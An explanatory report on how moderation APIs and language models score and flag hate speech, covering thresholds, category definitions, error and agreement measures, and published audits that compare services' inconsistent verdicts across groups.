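# Consistency of content moderation decisions across language models and moderation APIs

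## How a moderation system turns a text into a decision

Content moderation means deciding which posts, comments and messages may stay on a website or app, and what happens to the others. Busy services receive far more text than people can read, so they leave much of the sorting to a moderation system, meaning any software that judges whether a text breaks a rule. Many use another company's system through a moderation API (application programming interface). The customer's program sends a text over the internet to the company that runs the model and receives a verdict, but the customer can't see how the model reached it. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), an audit of five such services, reports that one of them, Google's Perspective, received 500 million requests a day in 2021.

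Researchers use the same services to measure how much hate speech a platform carries. In both uses, the verdict depends not only on the text but also on which system produced it, the settings the customer chose and the date. The less these other factors change the verdict, the more consistent moderation decisions are.

### From comment to action

Suppose a reader comments "Chess players are idiots and should shut up" under a newspaper's report of a tournament. The newspaper's software sends the comment to a moderation API, which returns a score, usually between 0 and 1, for each category of content it covers. The score for toxicity might be 0.84. To turn that score into a yes-or-no verdict, someone has to pick a threshold, and any text that scores at or above it is flagged as breaking the rule. The newspaper still has to decide what to do with flagged comments.

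An older version of Talk, a comment system for news sites, had a default threshold of 0.8 for Perspective's toxicity score. According to Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, a writer whose comment scored above the threshold got a warning and a chance to rewrite it. If the new version scored below the threshold, it appeared as normal. Otherwise, it went into a queue, where a moderator saw the score and accepted or rejected the comment. The chess comment, at 0.84, would have triggered the warning.

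ModsysML's *Google*, a set of notes copied from Perspective's documentation, gives the example of a platform with few moderators that publishes every comment scoring below 0.9 and holds the rest for review. A large publisher, in the same notes, might review every comment and spend extra time on those scoring between 0.3 and 0.7, where the model is uncertain. The same comment with the same score can therefore be held for review at one newspaper and published immediately at another, without either misusing the tool.

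Removal is only one possible action. Hartmann and colleagues list age barriers, blocking by country, temporary holds, warning labels and leaving the text out of recommendations. They also describe a hybrid system in which a person reviews only the texts that score close to the threshold, while sites with little money may simply delete whatever crosses it. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind Perspective, advises against full automation. Two platforms could agree on every flag and still treat their users differently, and a comparison of flags alone would not show this.

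The customer also makes choices before the system scores a text. Perspective's models scored each comment alone, without the article or the remark it replied to. At the time of the 2024 audit, OpenAI advised customers to split long texts into pieces of under 2,000 characters for better accuracy. As Hartmann and colleagues point out, it did not explain what to do when only some pieces were flagged.

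### Four types of system

Perspective, the best-known toxicity scorer, is due to close on 31 December 2026 under Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Between three and ten people rated each comment in its training data, and the model learned to predict the share of them who called it toxic, so six out of ten became 0.6. A score of 0.9 means the model predicts that nine in ten readers would call the comment toxic. It does not mean that the comment is nastier than one scored at 0.7. Perspective returns no flag, so customers set the threshold themselves.

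A moderation endpoint is a moderation API run by a language-model developer. OpenAI's endpoint returns an overall flag, a flag for each category, and a score from 0 to 1 that represents the model's confidence in each category. OpenAI sets the thresholds for the flags, but customers can ignore the flags and apply their own thresholds to the scores. OpenAI tells customers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block.

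Mistral, a French developer, works in much the same way but is more open about where its default threshold comes from. Its *Moderation & Guardrailing* describes the default as the threshold that performed best on the company's internal test set, and customers can change it for each category. In one of the worked examples, a request that scores only 0.3 for sexual content is blocked because the customer has set that threshold to 0.1. The threshold for hate in the same example is set to 1, which turns that category off.

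Guard models are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Meta publishes its Llama Guard models for anyone to download, so whoever runs a copy controls it. The prompt contains a list of forbidden categories and the conversation to check. Under the format in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, Llama Guard 4 replies with "safe", or with "unsafe" and the codes of the categories that the text violates. A language model produces such a reply by assigning a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, the model card for an earlier version, uses the probability for the first token as the score for "unsafe" and then applies a threshold. A user who takes the more probable word as the verdict has in effect chosen a threshold of about 0.5. Whether such scores are calibrated, meaning that they match the share of verdicts that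 are correct, is a separate question.

The last type needs no special training. Anyone can paste a text into a prompt for a general-purpose language model, such as GPT-4o or Claude, and ask whether the text is hate speech. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) asked four models of the time for both a numerical rating and a yes-or-no classification. They left out any definition of hate speech because they wanted each model's own notion of it. The model writes this rating as text, like the rest of its reply, and it need not match any probability inside the model. Whoever writes the prompt sets the scale and the threshold, unless the prompt asks only for yes or no.

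Some commercial services fit none of these types neatly. Microsoft's *Harm categories*, the documentation for its Azure moderation API, describes a severity scale from 0 to 7 that rates how serious the consequences of showing a text would be. A 4 on that scale measures severity, a 0.8 from Perspective is the expected share of readers who would be offended, and a 0.8 from OpenAI is the model's confidence. Using the same threshold for Perspective and OpenAI therefore does not make their verdicts comparable, even though both scores run from 0 to 1.

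Of the five services that Hartmann and colleagues tested in 2024, only Perspective gave customers real guidance on choosing thresholds. OpenAI mentioned that customers should choose them carefully. Google left the choice to users of its general-purpose text API and disclaimed responsibility for how anyone interpreted the scores.

### What the categories cover

Even a system that never made a mistake would disagree with another that enforced a different rule. The providers' definitions differ a good deal:

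| System and category | What counts | Characteristics named |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective, toxicity | Rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments that are likely to drive someone out of a discussion | None |
| OpenAI, hate | Expressing, inciting or promoting hate | Race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability status, caste |
| Mistral, hate and discrimination | Prejudice, hostility or calls for discrimination, including slurs and dehumanising language | Race, ethnicity, religion, gender, sexual orientation, disability, given as examples |
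| Llama Guard 4, hate | Hatefulness towards people; also content that perpetuates negative stereotypes | Race, colour, ethnicity, national origin, disability, religious affiliation, caste, sexual orientation, sex, gender identity, serious disease |

On these definitions the chess comment is toxic for Perspective, since it is plainly rude, and Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* makes no mention of groups in defining the term. It is not hate for OpenAI. Chess players happen to be OpenAI's own example of a group outside its protected list, and hateful content about them belongs under a separate category, harassment. Mistral has no general category for harassment or insults, so the comment seems to fall under nothing. Microsoft, on the other hand, puts harassment and bullying inside its hate category, together with attacks on personal appearance and body size. (All of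 this concerns the written rules. A model learns from labelled examples, and its actual scores may follow the rules only loosely.)

The systems would split differently on a politely worded argument that people of a certain caste should not hold public office. OpenAI's policy names caste. Mistral's list omits it but is open-ended, and its phrase "advocates discrimination" describes the argument exactly. Perspective's result would depend on whether readers found a courteous sentence "unreasonable" enough to make them leave the discussion. The policies also have smaller differences. OpenAI and Meta name nationality or national origin, which Mistral does not, and only Meta names serious disease. Meta also wrote Llama Guard's default categories as rules for what an AI model should not produce, so a newspaper that runs it on readers' comments is applying a policy written for chatbots unless the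 newspaper rewrites the categories, which Meta allows.

The choice of threshold can also change what a category covers. Level 2 of Microsoft's hate scale includes the sentence "I hate you", slurs quoted in dictionaries or research papers, and remarks by members of a group who don't intend to target that group. Level 4 includes "All [identity group] are ugly". With the same model and scores, a customer who flags content from level 2 upwards enforces something like a civility rule, while one who flags from level 4 upwards enforces a rule against hate speech.

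Anyone who compares systems has to decide which categories correspond. Fasching and Lelkes treated Perspective's toxicity score as a hate-speech score, although Perspective also offers a narrower score for attacks on identity. For each dataset, Hartmann and colleagues chose the categories from each service that best fit the labels and took the highest score among them. Both choices are reasonable, but they mean that some of the measured disagreement comes from different definitions rather than errors.

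### Measuring errors

To speak of errors at all, an auditor needs texts that people have already labelled as acceptable or rule-breaking. Three rates then describe how a system's flags compare with the labels:

- False-positive rate = acceptable texts that the system flags ÷ all acceptable texts
- Miss rate = rule-breaking texts that the system fails to flag ÷ all rule-breaking texts
- Precision = rule-breaking texts that the system flags ÷ all texts that it flags

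Precision depends heavily on how common rule-breaking is in the test, so it is easy to misread. For English chatbot responses, Meta reports that Llama Guard 3 has a precision of 0.947, a miss rate of 6.9% and a false-positive rate of 4.0%. These figures imply that a little over 40% of the test responses were unsafe. If the model kept the same miss rate and false-positive rate on a forum where 2% of posts break the rules, it would correctly flag about 19 of every 1,000 posts and wrongly flag about 39, and its precision would drop to 32%.

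All three rates also change with the threshold. Lowering it catches more rule-breaking texts but also flags more acceptable ones. AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on how the scores rank the texts, not on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen rule-breaking text has a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

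A moderation system can rank texts well and still make poor decisions if the platform sets its threshold badly. On ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection in which the hate is mostly implicit, Hartmann and colleagues measured a respectable AUC of 0.83 for Perspective. At the threshold used in the audit, however, Perspective missed 75% of the hateful texts and wrongly flagged only 1% of the others. A lower threshold would have caught more of the hateful texts but also wrongly flagged more of the others. A high miss rate in an audit may therefore be partly due to the threshold.

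Providers do not all publish the same measure, either. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives the area under the curve of precision against the share of bad texts caught. This area is 0.790 for hate, 0.711 for threatening hate and 0.950 for sexual content. Like precision itself, it depends on how common each kind of content was in the test data, so comparing 0.790 with an AUC of 0.83 does not show which system is better.

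### Measuring agreement

Comparing two systems with each other requires no human labels. Their agreement shows whether the choice of system affects the decisions, but not which system is right, because two systems can agree perfectly while making the same mistakes.

It is surprisingly easy to get the measurement wrong. Suppose that systems A and B each read the same 1,000 posts, and each flags 60:

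| | B flags | B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| A does not flag | 30 | 910 | 940 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

They give the same verdict on 30 + 910 posts, so their raw agreement is 94%. That sounds excellent, but most of it comes from posts that no sensible system would flag. Agreement coefficients try to correct for this by subtracting the agreement one would expect from chance. If P is the raw agreement and C the chance agreement, they all have the form

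coefficient = (P − C) / (1 − C)

so that 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance. They differ in how they calculate C.

For Cohen's kappa, imagine that each system scatters its flags at random while keeping its own flagging rate. Writing *a* and *b* for the shares of posts that A and B flag,

C = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) = 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.887

kappa = (0.94 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) ≈ 0.47

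Gwet's AC1 starts from a different idea: chance agreement arises when judges guess on hard cases, and a very lopsided split between flagged and unflagged posts is a sign that they rarely guess. With *q* for the average of the two flagging rates,

C = 2*q*(1 − *q*) = 2 × 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.113

AC1 = (0.94 − 0.113) / (1 − 0.113) ≈ 0.93

The same table gives a kappa of 0.47 and an AC1 of 0.93 because the two versions of C move in opposite directions as flags become rare. Two systems that pass nearly everything will nearly always agree by chance, so kappa's C approaches 1 and leaves little room for agreement beyond chance. AC1's C approaches 0, so AC1 ends up close to raw agreement. If A and B had each flagged half of the posts, with the same 60 disagreements, C would be 0.5 under both formulas and both coefficients would be 0.88.

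Neither is a mistake, but AC1 can greatly overstate agreement here. If A and B each scattered their 60 flags at random, they would share about four posts. Kappa would correctly be 0, but AC1 would still be 0.87. Kappa can also give awkward results. If each system flagged a single, different post, they would agree on 998 posts out of 1,000, yet kappa would be slightly below zero. Someone who mainly cares that ordinary posts are left alone could fairly object to that.

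The overlap among flags is a plainer measure. A and B together flag 90 posts, and both flag 30 of these, or a third. For the other 60, the decision depends on which system the platform uses. Neither system flags the remaining 910 posts. Comparing totals would not reveal this disagreement, because each system flags exactly 6% of the posts.

### Three meanings of consistency

The example is about whether different systems agree. Two other questions are also often called consistency, and good results on one do not guarantee good results on the others.

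Sending a system the same text twice, with nothing changed, tests whether its results are repeatable. A fixed classifier should return the same score apart from tiny numerical differences. A general language model usually picks its words with some randomness, so it may give a different decision the second time. Fasching and Lelkes set that randomness (the "temperature") to zero wherever they could, which reduces the variation but doesn't strictly rule it out. A system that always repeats its own decisions can still disagree with every other system.

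A moderation system's decisions can also change over time as the system itself changes. The natural measure of this is churn, the share of texts whose verdict changes when one version replaces another. OpenAI and Mistral both say that they mean to keep improving the models behind their endpoints, and that customers may need to recalibrate rules based on scores as a result. Customers can get some protection by requesting a fixed version. OpenAI's *Moderations* includes both a dated model name, omni-moderation-2024-09-26, and a name ending in "latest" that can point to a newer model later. Sometimes the categories change as well. Mistral has deprecated its 2411 moderation model in favour of one called 2603, which splits the old category of dangerous and criminal content into two. A platform with a threshold for the old category now has to set two new ones, and there may be no pair of values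 that reproduces its earlier decisions.

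## A controlled experiment: seven systems score the same sentences about 125 groups

When two systems disagree about a real post, the cause is hard to identify because the post's topic, tone, target and any slur could each explain the disagreement. Fasching and Lelkes avoided this problem by writing lists of sentence parts, joining them in every possible combination and sending the resulting sentences to seven moderation systems. Every group receives the same insults, so any difference in a system's average score between two groups comes from the words that name them.

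### Building the sentences

Each hateful sentence in the experiment begins with "all" or "some", names one of 125 groups and adds a hateful phrase, such as "are a plague on society". It may end with an incitement. Fasching and Lelkes wrote 25 weak incitements ("and we need to protest against them immediately"), 25 strong ones ("and they need to be exterminated") and 20 specific calls to action ("Let's burn their building down"). Including the option of no incitement, there are 71 possible endings.

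The paper reports 55 hateful phrases and 958,500 hateful sentences. These numbers can't both be right, since 55 phrases would give 976,250 sentences. With 54 phrases the arithmetic works:

2 × 125 × 54 × 71 = 958,500

The paper also puts the number of sentences per group at 7,668, which is 2 × 54 × 71, so 54 is almost certainly correct. As controls, there are 318,750 positive sentences ("All [group] are great people") and 60,000 neutral ones ("Some [group] are okay"). (The three sets add up to 500 more than the total of 1,336,750 in the paper. Neither slip is likely to affect the results.)

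The groups include Muslims, women and deaf people, but also Ivy League students, animal rights activists and Nazis. Thirty-two of the 125 group names are slurs, which the paper masks with labels like "Black_slur1".

Nobody labelled the sentences, and a sentence counts as hateful because its parts came from the hateful lists. Combining the parts in every possible way produces some odd cases among the 958,500 sentences, such as "Some KKK members are violent, and we need to protest against them immediately." Fasching and Lelkes included unprotected groups to see whether systems apply the same principles to everyone. But their definition of hate speech covers only attacks based on protected characteristics, so a system that followed it would give many of the sentences about unprotected groups a low score.

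Only one hateful sentence in 71 has no incitement, and 63% end with a strong incitement or a specific call to action. The averages therefore mostly reflect how the systems score incitement, not plain insults.

The seven systems were the OpenAI and Mistral moderation endpoints, Perspective, and four general language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, Facebook, Instagram and X do not disclose which models they use, but Fasching thinks it "highly likely" that they use or are seriously considering these systems or similar ones.

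The prompt for the general models asked for T or F, depending on whether the text needed flagging, and then a number from 1 (no hate speech) through 5 (moderate) to 10 (extreme). Fasching and Lelkes chose this prompt after trying ten prompts on 1,000 sentences, ten times each. Within each model, the answers had a Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement coefficient that can handle more than two sets of ratings, above 0.9. The prompt's wording is therefore unlikely to explain the differences between these four models, at least for sentences of this kind.

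### Average scores

The table gives each system's mean score for all the hateful sentences, and for the sentences about two of the groups.

| System | All groups | "Woke people" | Christians | Christians minus "woke people" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral endpoint | 0.943 | 0.943 | 0.970 | 0.027 |
| Mistral Large | 0.797 | 0.739 | not stated | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.583 to 0.714 | 0.646 | 0.711 | 0.065 |
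| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.583 to 0.714 | 0.538 | 0.642 | 0.104 |
| OpenAI endpoint | 0.583 to 0.714 | 0.417 | 0.814 | 0.397 |
| GPT-4o | 0.569 | 0.464 | 0.588 | 0.124 |
| Perspective | 0.514 | 0.508 | 0.588 | 0.080 |

(For three of the systems, the paper's text gives only the range within which their overall means fall.)

The numbers in the "all groups" column are not on one scale, so they cannot be read as a ranking from strict to lenient. The general models rated severity from 1 to 10. The text reports interquartile ranges (the width of the middle half of the scores) for three of them, and these are 0.111, 0.333 and 0.444. They match 1/9, 3/9 and 4/9, which suggests that Fasching and Lelkes converted each rating *r* into (*r* − 1)/9. If so, GPT-4o's mean of 0.569 is an average rating of about 6.1, somewhat more severe than "moderate hate speech". A score of 0.569 from OpenAI's endpoint would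 instead be a level of confidence that the text breaks the rule.

Even two confidence scores may not be comparable. If OpenAI squared all its scores and its threshold, a score of 0.8 would become 0.64 and a threshold of 0.40 would become 0.16. The verdicts would not change, but the mean score would drop, so the endpoint would look more lenient.

Perspective could also be at the bottom of the table because the experiment used its toxicity score instead of its identity-attack score. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service. They found that researchers who use the identity-attack score as a proxy for hate speech usually acknowledge that the two differ, while others use the toxicity score without mentioning its mismatch with hate speech.

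Comparing groups within one system is safer, because the scale stays the same. The average score from OpenAI's endpoint rises by 0.397 when "Christians" replaces "woke people" in otherwise identical sentences. None of the other systems with both figures moves by more than 0.124. This is roughly what OpenAI's written policy calls for, since its hate category covers religion but not political attitudes. (The paper does not specify whether its OpenAI score comes from the hate category alone.)

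Mistral's moderation model of November 2024 also had a hate category limited to protected characteristics. Yet its endpoint gave sentences about "woke people" a mean score of 0.943, the same as its average for all groups. Part of the disagreement about "woke people" is therefore because one system's scores roughly matched its written policy and the other's didn't. Even without OpenAI's endpoint, the means for "woke people" range from 0.464 to 0.943, so policy differences don't fully explain the disagreement.

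### Spread within a system and within a category

OpenAI's endpoint had the widest interquartile range of the seven systems, at 0.747. Fasching and Lelkes take this to mean its decisions were less consistent. They call Mistral's endpoint, which had a range of 0.014, remarkably consistent.

That reading seems wrong, or at least premature. The sentences range from "Some Boomers are too sensitive" to demands for extermination. A system that scores the first near 0 and the second near 1 will have a wide spread because it distinguishes between them. A system that gave every sentence 0.95 would have no spread, and its scores wouldn't help a moderator who wanted to deal with the worst posts first.

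Scores broken down by incitement level would do much to settle this. If a system's scores rise steadily from no incitement to strong incitement, much of the spread in its scores comes from correctly distinguishing between levels of incitement. The experiment is ideal for this test, but the paper does not report scores by incitement level or compare scores for "all" and "some". The Annenberg School for Communication describes follow-up work on incitement and a comparison of the systems' results with human perceptions of hate speech.

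The same problem probably affects a figure meant to measure disagreement between systems. The paper reports a standard deviation above 0.2 across the seven systems for 98 of the 125 groups. But the seven means for "woke people", one of its leading examples of disagreement, have a standard deviation of only about 0.18, so the reported figures probably include variation among sentences as well as among systems.

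The results by category need care for a different reason:

| Category | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual orientation | 0.822 | 0.194 |
| Race | 0.786 | 0.231 |
| Gender | 0.769 | 0.223 |
| Religion | 0.737 | 0.246 |
| Disabilities | 0.719 | 0.252 |
| Occupation | 0.696 | 0.251 |
| Migration | 0.686 | 0.270 |
| Age | 0.599 | 0.288 |
| Class | 0.576 | 0.296 |
| Ideology | 0.557 | 0.280 |
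| Education | 0.557 | 0.311 |
| Interest group | 0.500 | 0.311 |

Fasching and Lelkes conclude that the systems recognise hate against traditionally protected groups more readily and evaluate it more consistently. The first claim is plausible, but going by the published list of groups, five of the eight entries for sexual orientation and six of the nine for gender are slurs, while education seems to have none. A sentence with a slur in it would probably score higher whichever group it named, so the table mixes the effect of the group with the effect of the slur.

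The high averages also make the standard deviations look smaller. A score between 0 and 1 with mean *m* can have a standard deviation of at most √(*m*(1 − *m*)), which is 0.38 for sexual orientation and 0.50 for interest groups. The reported values are 51% and 62% of those limits, so some difference remains after accounting for the averages. The difference between religion and ideology disappears, because both are at 56% of their limits.

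### Where each system starts to flag

All the systems except Perspective returned a flag as well as a score, so Fasching and Lelkes could work out how the two are related. They used logistic regression, which models the probability of a flag as an S-shaped function of the score *s*:

P(flag) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *bs*))

The regression picks the values of *a* and *b* that best fit the observed flags. The curve crosses 50% where *a* + *bs* = 0, so a flag becomes more likely than not at

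*s** = −*a*/*b*

For example, with *a* = −6 and *b* = 12, *s** is 0.5. A sentence that scores 0.4 has a 23% chance of being flagged, and one that scores 0.6 has a 77% chance. A larger *b* makes the curve more like a step.

The two moderation endpoints each flagged sentences above a threshold score. Mistral's flagged every sentence that scored above 0.629 and none below, whichever group the sentence named. OpenAI's threshold was about 0.40. Neither company had documented its threshold, so this result is useful to anyone who relies on the default flags.

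For the general models, the crossing point varied by group, typically falling between 0.4 and 0.6 for DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Large. Mistral Large crossed at around 0.4 for Christians and "woke people", around 0.5 for Asians and above 0.6 for anti-Black slurs, meaning that it flagged sentences with these slurs only at higher severity ratings. However, it often refused to rate sentences with pejorative terms, so the estimate for slurs depends on the sentences it did rate.

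Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had crossing points of practically zero for some slurs. Claude's mean score for sentences with the most severe anti-Black slur was 1.0, and it flagged nearly all of them. With hardly any low scores or unflagged sentences, the regression has too little data to locate a crossing point, so the near-zero values don't mean that the models would flag a sentence they had rated as harmless.

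A more basic reason not to treat these points as thresholds is that the prompt asked for the flag before the number, so the model did not get its flag by comparing a written number with a cut-off. The crossing point only summarises how the two answers relate. If a model started rating sentences about one group more harshly but still flagged the same ones, its crossing point for that group would move even though its decisions stayed the same.

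### Equal thresholds and unequal treatment

A single threshold for everyone, as the endpoints have, sounds fairer than thresholds that vary by group. It isn't necessarily. Suppose a system adds an amount *d* to the score whenever a sentence names group G, and flags anything that reaches the threshold *t*. Then

score + *d* ≥ *t* is the same condition as score ≥ *t* − *d*

so the system treats G exactly as if G had a lower threshold. With *t* = 0.40 and *d* = 0.15, a sentence that would score 0.30 about anyone else scores 0.45 about G, and the system flags it. Fasching and Lelkes make the same point when they warn that a fixed threshold may only shift the bias upstream, into the scores. Whether unequal scores are a bias is a question about the rule, though. A policy that protects religion but not political attitudes requires some inequality between Christians and "woke people".

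The paper reports no flagging rate for any system, so it never directly shows how often two of them reach opposite verdicts. Its figures do give a minimum for the two endpoints:

- Mistral's endpoint leaves a sentence unflagged only if it scores below 0.629. If *u* is the unflagged share, the mean can be at most 1 − 0.371*u*. The mean is 0.943, so *u* is at most about 15%.
- The middle half of the scores from OpenAI's endpoint is 0.747 wide. Since no score exceeds 1, the bottom quarter must lie at or below 0.253, which is under the threshold of 0.40. At least 25% of the sentences therefore go unflagged.

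So Mistral's endpoint must have flagged more than 86,000 sentences, at least 9% of the hateful ones, that OpenAI's did not flag. The true figure could be much higher. This minimum holds even if the two scores mean different things, so it is better evidence of inconsistency than the gap between the averages. However, OpenAI's endpoint may have flagged some of these sentences under another category, such as harassment.

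### Praise, with and without slurs

For positive sentences without slurs, most systems had mean scores below 0.02, while Mistral's endpoint and Perspective averaged around 0.1. These are average scores, although Fasching and Lelkes call them false-positive rates. Their appendix titled "False Positive Rate" also gives only averages, and Mistral's endpoint averages more than 0.1 there for praise of blind people, white-collar workers and Republicans.

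An average score of 0.1 from Mistral's endpoint is compatible with very different error rates. The endpoint would flag no sentences if they all scored 0.1, but almost 16% of them if some scored just over 0.629 and the rest scored 0. Perspective has no false-positive rate until a customer chooses a threshold.

Extreme averages are more informative, and some show clear disagreement over the same sentences. For positive sentences about white nationalists and KKK members, Mistral's endpoint averaged more than 0.99, so it must have flagged at least 97% of them. OpenAI's endpoint averaged 0.02 and 0.03. For praise of "alt-right members", Mistral's endpoint averaged 0.957 and GPT-4o averaged 0.000.

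It is less clear which side is wrong. Fasching and Lelkes present the high scores as false positives and suggest that Mistral and Google treat the group's identity as a primary signal, while OpenAI gives more weight to the sentence's sentiment. But a platform might well want to remove "All white nationalists are great people", and OpenAI's own category includes content that promotes hate, so OpenAI's low score could be a false negative. Perspective gave praise of white nationalists only 0.263 but praise of "stupid people" 0.596, which is sensible for a toxicity score because "stupid people" is itself an insult.

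Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's endpoint differed most on sentences such as "All [slur] are great people". For racial slurs, especially anti-Black ones, Claude's average scores ranged from 0.855 to 0.998, while the OpenAI endpoint's ranged from 0.018 to 0.142. With an average of 0.142, OpenAI's endpoint could have flagged at most 36% of the sentences at a threshold of 0.40. Across all seven systems, positive sentences with the most severe anti-Black slur averaged 0.616, those with antisemitic and homophobic slurs averaged a little over 0.5, and those with "commies" averaged below 0.035. The paper calls these sentences implicit hate speech, a term that normally means hate expressed through stereotype, irony or code, without slurs.

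Claude treated the slur as harmful regardless of the rest of the sentence, while OpenAI's endpoint gave more weight to the praise. Either could be right depending on who is speaking, which the template sentences don't specify. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, examined 300 real posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community judged whether each post reclaimed the slur, for example to express pride or friendship, or used it to disparage.

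OpenAI's endpoint often gave the reclaimed posts higher hate and harassment scores than the share of annotators who found them derogatory. It also gave near-zero hate scores to many derogatory uses of one of the slurs, the b-word. The tolerance it showed towards slurs in the templates is therefore a poor guide to what it does with real posts. (Chance and Chang also report written answers from this endpoint, which OpenAI's guide does not offer as an output, so the scores are the safer part of their comparison.)

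### Real language and newer models

Fasching and Lelkes acknowledge that templates lack the coded language, cultural references and new slang of real abuse, and that they tested only English. A system that does well on "All [group] are criminals" may miss a hateful joke with no obvious insult. The experiment also can't show how often systems disagree on a real forum, because real forums contain far fewer calls for extermination and far more borderline remarks.

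The models are also old, since the study dates from the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and Mistral has since replaced its moderation model. Once Perspective closes, researchers will be unable to repeat the experiment with the original seven systems. Nobody appears to have rerun the 125-group design on 2026 models.

The closest comparable experiment is in *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026). It used HateCheck, a published set of test sentences with human-validated labels. HateCheck includes 421 templates, 325 of them hateful, that are worded identically for seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. In September 2026, Wang and Song gave the sentences to four general language models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash.

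Unlike Fasching and Lelkes, they analysed verdicts, which avoids the problem of incompatible scales. All four models did well overall on the full HateCheck set. Their balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on hateful sentences and on acceptable ones, was between 0.953 and 0.966. But changing only the group could reverse the verdict. Hy4 gave mixed verdicts on 10.5% of the hateful templates, DeepSeek on 6.2%, GLM on 2.2% and MiniMax on 0.9%.

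Most of the misses were sentences about women. Wang and Song compared each group's miss rate with the average for the other six groups on the same templates. The rate for women was 8.3 percentage points higher for Hy4 and 4.4 points higher for DeepSeek. Hy4 passed "I really can't stand women like you" as dislike of one person, but flagged the same sentence about trans people as an attack on a group.

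This is compatible with the 2025 results, even though gender was among the highest-scoring categories there. Most of the gender entries in that study were slurs, and the category also included trans people, so its average could be high even if the ordinary word "women" scored low.

Wang and Song found a similar effect of slurs on false positives. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the acceptable sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of its 13 errors on sentences about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. When Wang and Song compared only identically worded templates, the excess false positive rate for Black people was 3.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 7.8.

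Their study supports the narrower of the 2025 findings, that the name of a group can change a model's verdict on an otherwise identical sentence. It doesn't test the broader finding, about differences between commercial services, because it includes no moderation endpoint and none of the American models. The size of the group effect also varied greatly between models, so a platform can't assume that one model's figure applies to another.

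## Audits of commercial services: false positives and misses on human-labelled text

Fasching and Lelkes had no human labels for their template sentences, so they could show that two services disagreed but not which was wrong. In 2024, Hartmann and colleagues used labelled texts and sent about five million queries to five commercial services: Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation endpoint and Perspective.

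### Error rates on four datasets

All four datasets in the audit are in English. Civil Comments contains online comments averaging 48 words, and its hate is mostly explicit. HateXplain contains short posts, and its hate is also explicit. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), which contains real posts, and ToxiGen, which contains partly machine-written sentences, concentrate on implicit hate. Hartmann and colleagues ran the main tests in March and April 2024 and repeated them in June and July, with consistent results.

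| Service | Civil Comments: false positives | Civil Comments: misses | ToxiGen: false positives | ToxiGen: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 5.6% | 33.2% (probably about 54%) |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

OpenAI's miss rate on ToxiGen looks like a mistake. When half the texts are hateful,

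accuracy = 1 − (false-positive rate + miss rate) / 2

so OpenAI's accuracy should be 80.6%, but the paper gives 70.3%. For the other nine pairs of rates in the table, the formula matches the reported accuracy to within about 0.1 points. An accuracy of 70.3% would require a miss rate of about 54%. The reported F1, a measure that combines precision with the share of texts caught, also fits 54% and not 33%. The published paper prints 33.2% in both places where it gives the rate.

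The correction moves OpenAI's endpoint from the lowest miss rate of the five services on ToxiGen (33.2%) to the third lowest (54%), behind Google and Amazon. It still has the highest AUC on that dataset, 0.872, so it ranked the texts better than the others did and probably needed a lower threshold.

The table also shows how much the errors depend on the text. Perspective missed about a fifth of the hateful texts in Civil Comments and three quarters of those in ToxiGen. Its false-positive rate was 1.2% on ToxiGen but 42.3% on HateXplain, where none of the five services did better than 41.1% and Google's reached 76.8%. To judge by the words behind the false positives there, many of the acceptable posts contain profanity, insults or slurs. (The HateXplain figures fit together only if about 59% of the texts were hateful, although the paper describes every dataset as balanced. This affects the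 accuracy figures but not the two error rates.)

Perspective has no single false-positive rate, and no service was best on every dataset. Amazon had the highest accuracy on Civil Comments and SBIC, OpenAI had the highest on HateXplain, and the two were nearly equal on ToxiGen. A newspaper that wants to know which service suits its readers' comments would have to label a sample of those comments and test the services on it.

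### What the rates would mean on a forum

Half of the texts in a balanced test are hateful, which is far more than on most forums. Suppose a forum receives 100,000 comments, of which 2,000 are hateful, and that each service keeps its error rates from Civil Comments:

| Service | Hateful comments flagged | Acceptable comments flagged | All flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
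| Perspective | 1,582 | 3,234 | 4,816 | 33% |
| Amazon | 1,838 | 7,350 | 9,188 | 20% |
| OpenAI | 1,488 | 16,758 | 18,246 | 8% |
| Microsoft | 1,438 | 19,992 | 21,430 | 7% |
| Google | 1,964 | 57,232 | 59,196 | 3% |

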